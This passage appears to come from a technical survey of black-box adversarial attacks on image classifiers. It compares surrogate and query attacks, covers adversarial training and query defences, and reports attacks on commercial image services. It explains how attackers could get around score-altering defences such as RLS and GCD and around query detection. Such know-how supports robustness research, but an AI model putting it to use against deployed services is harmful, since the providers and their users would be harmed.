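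An attack that uses a surrogate may need more queries than a good attack that works without one. With ε = 0.05, P-RGF averaged 178 to 436 queries on four undefended ImageNet networks, while TREMBA averaged 8 to 27. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged 134 on a ResNet-50 in the tests by Javeri and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but it suggests that random search can need fewer queries than gradient estimation, even when a surrogate guides the estimate.

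Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 attacks, found that score-based attacks with surrogates generally needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations. The best score-based attack was MCG, which trains a generator on several surrogates so that it can adapt to a new target after a few queries. However, its advantage depends heavily on the target. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, allowed each attack 100 queries per image:

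| Target | MCG, trained on surrogates | AdvFlow, no surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.6% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 49.4% | 5.8% |
| Swin (transformer) | 23.8% | 4.1% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Vision Mamba (state-space model) | 32.1% | 8.1% |
| MambaVision (state-space model) | 20.9% | 3.4% |

MCG averaged four queries per success on the ResNet-50 but about 30 or more on the other models. It beat AdvFlow on all of them, but AdvFlow is a weak representative of attacks without surrogates. In tests by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack needed no more than about 100 queries for half the images on a vision transformer, with ε = 0.05. An attacker who can see the target's scores and make a few hundred queries per image, but has no surrogate resembling the target, may therefore do better with random search such as Square Attack.

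Combining surrogates with queries is most useful for targeted attacks under a tight query limit, where plain transfer often fails and gradient estimation needs too many queries. The combination takes more computation, however. With 20 surrogates, BASES took about 18 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to craft the image for each query, compared with 2.4 seconds with four.

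## Robust models and query defences against black-box attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who can read its gradients. Attackers who cannot read them usually do less damage, but how much less depends heavily on the surrogate model they use to craft perturbations. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, and a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers this to 45.8%. Perturbations crafted on an independently trained copy of the network lower it to 64.2%, and those crafted on a network without adversarial training lower it only to 86.0%.

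Transfer attacks from the copy therefore cause more than half of the white-box damage (23.1 of 41.5 points), while those from the ordinary network cause almost none. The white-box attack does the most damage, so these results show no sign of gradient masking. Anyone who tested only transfer from the ordinary network would wrongly conclude that the model was almost immune to transfer attacks.

### Robust ImageNet models

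Djilani and colleagues ran a much broader test on ImageNet against nine robust models from RobustBench. They applied 14 untargeted attacks to 5,000 validation images, with a budget of 4/255. Ten were pure transfer attacks, most of which used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. BASES combined queries with ten ordinary surrogates, and TREMBA combined them with four. Square Attack used only the target's scores and SignFlip only its labels, with up to 1,000 queries per image.

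The table gives success rates for five of the targets, where any changed prediction counts as a success. AutoAttack is the white-box comparison.

| Robust target | AutoAttack | Ten transfer attacks | BASES | TREMBA | SignFlip | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 0.9–2.3% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 4.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 1.0–2.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 0.9–2.8% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
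| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 0.2–1.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 26.0% | 0.2–1.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 8.7% |

Against an ordinary ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeds on 89.6% of images, BASES on 81.1%, and LGV, a transfer attack that uses many versions of its surrogate, on 90.1%. Against the robust ResNet-50, all three succeed on less than 4%. Giving TREMBA four times as many iterations raised its success rate only from 3.6% to 5.2%, and the same increase did not help BASES.

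Square Attack succeeds much more often because it doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target. It achieves 33% to 41% of AutoAttack's success rate on these five models, while the best transfer attack achieves 4% to 7%. White-box robustness carries over to black-box attacks, but an attacker who can see the model's scores still has a real chance of success.

The AutoAttack ranking is only a rough guide to black-box robustness. The large models resist every kind of attack better than the ResNets do, but differences within each group are less consistent. For example, most transfer attacks succeed slightly more often against the robust ResNet-50 than against the robust ResNet-18, although AutoAttack succeeds less often.

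One model combines a robust network with an ordinary one. It has the lowest AutoAttack success rate of the nine, at 25.5%, but it is more vulnerable than the Swin-L to BASES (which succeeds on 4.8% of images, compared with 1.3%) and to the momentum attack (2.0%, compared with 0.6%). Djilani and colleagues suggest that this is because the ordinary component shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates.

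Larger perturbations weaken the protection without removing it. At 16/255, four times the original budget, the transfer attacks succeed on 10% to 18% of images against the robust ResNet-50 and on 2% to 7% against the Swin-L. TREMBA succeeds on 32.7% and 16.4%, respectively.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Defense That Attacks*, eight large architectures averaged 78.3% with ordinary training and 64.3% with adversarial training at a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Some of the gap may come from other differences in training, because the ordinary models used published weights while the robust ones were trained for the study.

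### Why another benchmark reports 40% to 50%

In the transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues, nearly all attacks have success rates between 39% and 51% against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, and OPS reaches 60.9%. These rates seem to contradict the results above, but the benchmark uses a budget of 16/255 and counts clean images the model already misclassifies as successes.

The weakest attacks score just over 39%, so the clean error is probably no higher than that. It is also unlikely to be much lower, because the eight adversarially trained models in *Defense That Attacks* misclassified 32% to 43% of clean images, and a smaller ResNet-50 trained in the same way misclassified 39.4%.

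If the clean error is about 39%, the momentum attack adds one to two percentage points, PGN about 10 and OPS about 22. OPS would then fool the model on more than a third of the images it normally classifies correctly, using only an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues did not test OPS, so their transfer results may understate how effective the best current attacks are, especially at larger budgets.

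Their measure counts any changed prediction, which may partly explain why the momentum attack scores 10.5% on their robust ResNet-50 at 16/255 but adds little in the other benchmark.

### Do robust surrogates transfer better?

The original CIFAR-10 results suggest using a robust surrogate against a robust target. Djilani and colleagues tested this by replacing an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with a highly robust network of the same architecture, again at 4/255. For BASES and TREMBA, they used robust ensembles. The change raised the success rate of eleven attacks against four robust targets by an average of about 6.5 percentage points. The momentum attack's success rate against the Swin-L, for example, rose from 0.5% to 8.9%. They also found that the input gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

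Against an ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates did much worse, lowering success by 35 points on average. The momentum attack fell from 51.6% to 16.0%.

*Defense That Attacks* found that robust surrogates were better against both kinds of target. It used small versions of four architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training, to attack 16 larger models. The attack was a momentum method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, with a budget of 16/255. These are the targets' average accuracies:

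| Targets | Clean images | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

The studies agree that attacks transfer better to robust targets from robust surrogates, but they disagree about ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on "little robustness", examined how a surrogate's training affects transfer on CIFAR-10. Against an adversarially trained VGG-16, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded on 22.5% of images, while attacks from a ResNet-18 with matching adversarial training succeeded on 69.6%.

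The surrogates' robustness is one possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that only mild adversarial training helps a surrogate, because it provides most of the smoothing, while stronger training further reduces gradient alignment.

The surrogates in the two ImageNet studies fit this explanation. Those in *Defense That Attacks* were trained on perturbations of 2/255 and kept only 7% to 14% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. The WideResNet in the other study was much more robust. Even after Djilani and colleagues randomly altered its skip connections for one of their attacks, the resulting networks averaged 51.5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

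LGV unintentionally tests the same idea. It continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, which reduced the robust WideResNet's robust accuracy to zero. The resulting networks fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images, nearly as many as the 87.4% when LGV started from an ordinary network, but fooled the robust Swin-L on only 1.6%. Losing its robustness apparently made the surrogate suitable for attacking ordinary targets but not robust ones, although LGV's use of many networks may also have contributed.

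The attack budget also matters, because smoothness matters more over longer distances. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly smoothness and gradient alignment each correlated with success on eight target models. For all eight, the correlation with smoothness was higher at a budget of 16/255 than at 4/255, and the correlation with alignment was lower. For a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70, and the correlation with alignment fell from 0.88 to 0.59. The shift was much smaller for some other targets.

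This favours robust surrogates at 16/255, the budget in *Defense That Attacks*, over the 4/255 in the other study. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that varied both the attack budget and the strength of adversarial training. They crafted images on surrogates trained on ImageNette and sent them to three commercial image-recognition services. The strong training used perturbations five times as large as the mild training. These are the success rates for untargeted attacks:

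| Service | Attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Mild adversarial training | Strong adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/255 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| A | 16/255 | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| B | 8/255 | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| B | 16/255 | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| C | 8/255 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| C | 16/255 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

The mildly trained surrogate did best in every row. At 8/255, the strongly trained one did worse than the ordinary surrogate on all three services. At 16/255, it did better on two and almost as well on the third. This is good evidence that the ImageNet studies can both be right about ordinary targets.

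These two factors may not explain the whole disagreement. Strong training caused a loss of at most eight points in the commercial tests, but the momentum attack in the ImageNet study lost 36. Some of the difference may come from the similar architectures of WideResNet and ResNet-50, which already gave an ordinary surrogate an advantage in that study. In *Defense That Attacks*, ordinary surrogates beat robust ones in only five of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets, and three of those five paired a small model with a larger version of itself. None of the three studies varied robustness, budget and architecture together, so the contribution of each remains uncertain.

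*Defense That Attacks* warns that widespread adversarial training could make robust models more dangerous to one another. Its results only weakly support that warning, because the attacks used eight times the perturbation budget used to train the models. White-box PGD at 5/255, less than a third of the attack budget, already reduced the adversarially trained models' accuracy to between 3% and 13%. BASES, using robust surrogates, had a 12.6% success rate against the Swin-L at 4/255, which is better evidence that robust models can help attackers, though the effect is much smaller.

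### Defences aimed at queries

A provider can also leave the classifier unchanged and restrict or alter its outputs. The simplest option is to return only the predicted label. Under the same limit of 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 16.1% of images against the robust ResNet-50, and SignFlip, which uses only labels, succeeded on 4.3%. However, customers who need confidence scores no longer get them, and an attacker can respond by making more queries.

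**Added noise.** Some defences add random noise to the image before classifying it, and others add it to the scores. Suppose two probes of a gradient attack have losses that differ by 0.002, and the defence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each measured loss. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.014, about seven times the signal. To reduce the noise to half the signal, the attacker must repeat each query 200 times and average the results.

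The attacker can save queries by using a larger probe. If the loss is close to linear, a probe ten times as large produces a difference of 0.02, and two repetitions are enough for the same accuracy. Averaging over noise in the image also gives the attacker the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is what NES estimates anyway.

Random search can tolerate noise if its steps are large. When an improvement in the loss equals the standard deviation of the noise, comparing two noisy answers gives the wrong result 24% of the time. For an improvement a tenth as large, the error rate is 47%, little better than guessing. Noise should therefore hinder SimBA, which takes small steps, more than Square Attack.

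Noise strong enough to stop a determined attacker can also change predictions for ordinary users. Djilani and colleagues cite work that reduced this side effect by fine-tuning the classifier on noisy images. They also cite a defence that randomises the network's hidden features, which resisted query attacks better than adding noise to the image did and lost little accuracy.

The defence Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) can mislead an attacker without using randomness. It changes the model's scores so that the loss slopes the wrong way locally, while keeping the loss's overall trend and the predicted label.

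A simplified version of the defence takes the true class's lead over its strongest rival and reverses the order of values within each interval between whole numbers. A lead of 3.2 becomes 3.8, and 3.1 becomes 3.9, so a small step that reduces the true lead from 3.2 to 3.1 appears to increase it. But a lead of 2.2 becomes 2.8, so a larger step that reduces the true lead from 3.2 to 2.2 still appears to help the attacker. An attacker can adapt by taking larger steps or by testing the direction that looks worse. Label-only attacks are unaffected because the predicted class doesn't change.

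RLS, a defence from 2026, multiplies all the scores by a random number before the softmax. This disrupts comparisons between answers to different queries, but some comparisons within a single answer still work. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the random number times the difference between their scores, so dividing one such difference by another cancels the random number. An attacker who sees all the probabilities could in principle avoid the defence by using such a ratio, much like the ratio loss in AutoAttack.

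**Gradient confusion.** Javeri and colleagues propose the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which chooses the misleading direction deliberately. Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities, which the attacker wants to reduce, and let f̃ be the same gap in the answer the service returns. For each query, GCD looks for altered probabilities that

minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, with Σ |p̃ₖ − pₖ| ≤ ξ and the same predicted class,

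where p and p̃ are the original and altered probabilities and ξ limits the total change. If the inner product is negative, an attacker who reduces the visible gap by a small enough step increases the real one.

GCD needs no retraining and does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the predicted class unchanged. It is also deterministic, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. In experiments with a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, Javeri and colleagues found that it substantially lowered the success rates of four score-based attacks. They report that it was also effective against adaptive attacks. Its drawbacks are that the service must compute gradients as well as a prediction, and customers receive less accurate confidence scores.

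The defence can alter the probabilities by a total of at most ξ, so it can change the gap by at most ξ. It cannot hide a step that lowers the true gap by more than 2ξ, because the visible gap must also fall. With ξ = 0.1, if the true gap falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the visible gap starts at 0.6 or more and ends at 0.5 or less. An attack that tests large changes can exploit this. The defence is strongest when the classifier is very confident, because even a useful step may then change the probabilities by much less than ξ.

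Javeri and colleagues also say that GCD provably slows attacks that estimate gradients, but their theorem proves less than that. Let q be the share of queries that receive unaltered answers, T the number of attack steps and A the average inner product of the true and visible gradients, both smoothed by the attacker's random probes. The theorem implies that

average squared length of the true gradient ≤ C / (q√T) − A(1 − q) / q,

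where C depends on q and on properties of the two loss functions. A negative A makes the right side larger. However, this is an upper limit on the remaining gradient, so raising it only weakens the attacker's guarantee of progress. It does not prove that the attack takes longer. When the service alters every answer, q is zero and the theorem no longer limits the true gradient at all. The case for GCD therefore rests on the experiments.

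**Detecting related queries.** A provider can store a compact fingerprint of each image and flag customers who send many near-duplicates, without changing its answers. NES should be easy to detect because its probes barely differ from one another. This defence requires extra storage and computation, and it may flag innocent customers who send video frames or several edits of one photograph.

An attacker can adapt by making larger and more varied changes, or by spreading queries over several accounts if the provider checks each account separately. Good surrogate models also greatly reduce the number of queries needed. BASES can succeed with only a few per image, too few for most detectors to distinguish from normal use.

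### Deployed image services

With commercial services, unlike laboratory targets, researchers usually don't know how the provider trained the model or whether it has defences. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of service affected success at least as much as the choice of surrogate. At 16/255, attacks from the best surrogate for each service succeeded on 28.4% of images for service A, 63.8% for B and 93.4% for C. These surrogates were trained with SAM and a penalty on input gradients, without adversarial training.

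The low rate for service A does not show that its model is robust. The service may process images differently or use broader labels, so that a changed answer still counts as correct. With an ordinary surrogate and a budget of 8/255, targeted attacks on service A succeeded on 23.0% of images, while untargeted attacks, which are easier, succeeded on only 9.4%. Doubling the budget raised the targeted rate by less than one percentage point. The two rates probably reflect different definitions of success, and many of the targeted successes may have little to do with the perturbation.

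Image processing can also make attacks less successful without making the classifier more robust. If a service crops or shrinks an image, it removes some of the perturbation before the image reaches the model. Djilani and colleagues cite research in which such steps made attacks seven times less effective when the attacker did not know about them. Attacks designed to account for the processing easily overcame it.

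The commercial results from Zhang and colleagues date from 2023, and the services may have changed since. In 2026 tests by Liang and colleagues, two commercial models misdescribed most of the perturbed photographs. These tests used a budget of 16/255, so they provide little evidence about fainter perturbations. Both teams crafted their images entirely on surrogates, so adding noise, altering scores or detecting related queries would not have interfered with the search for a perturbation.
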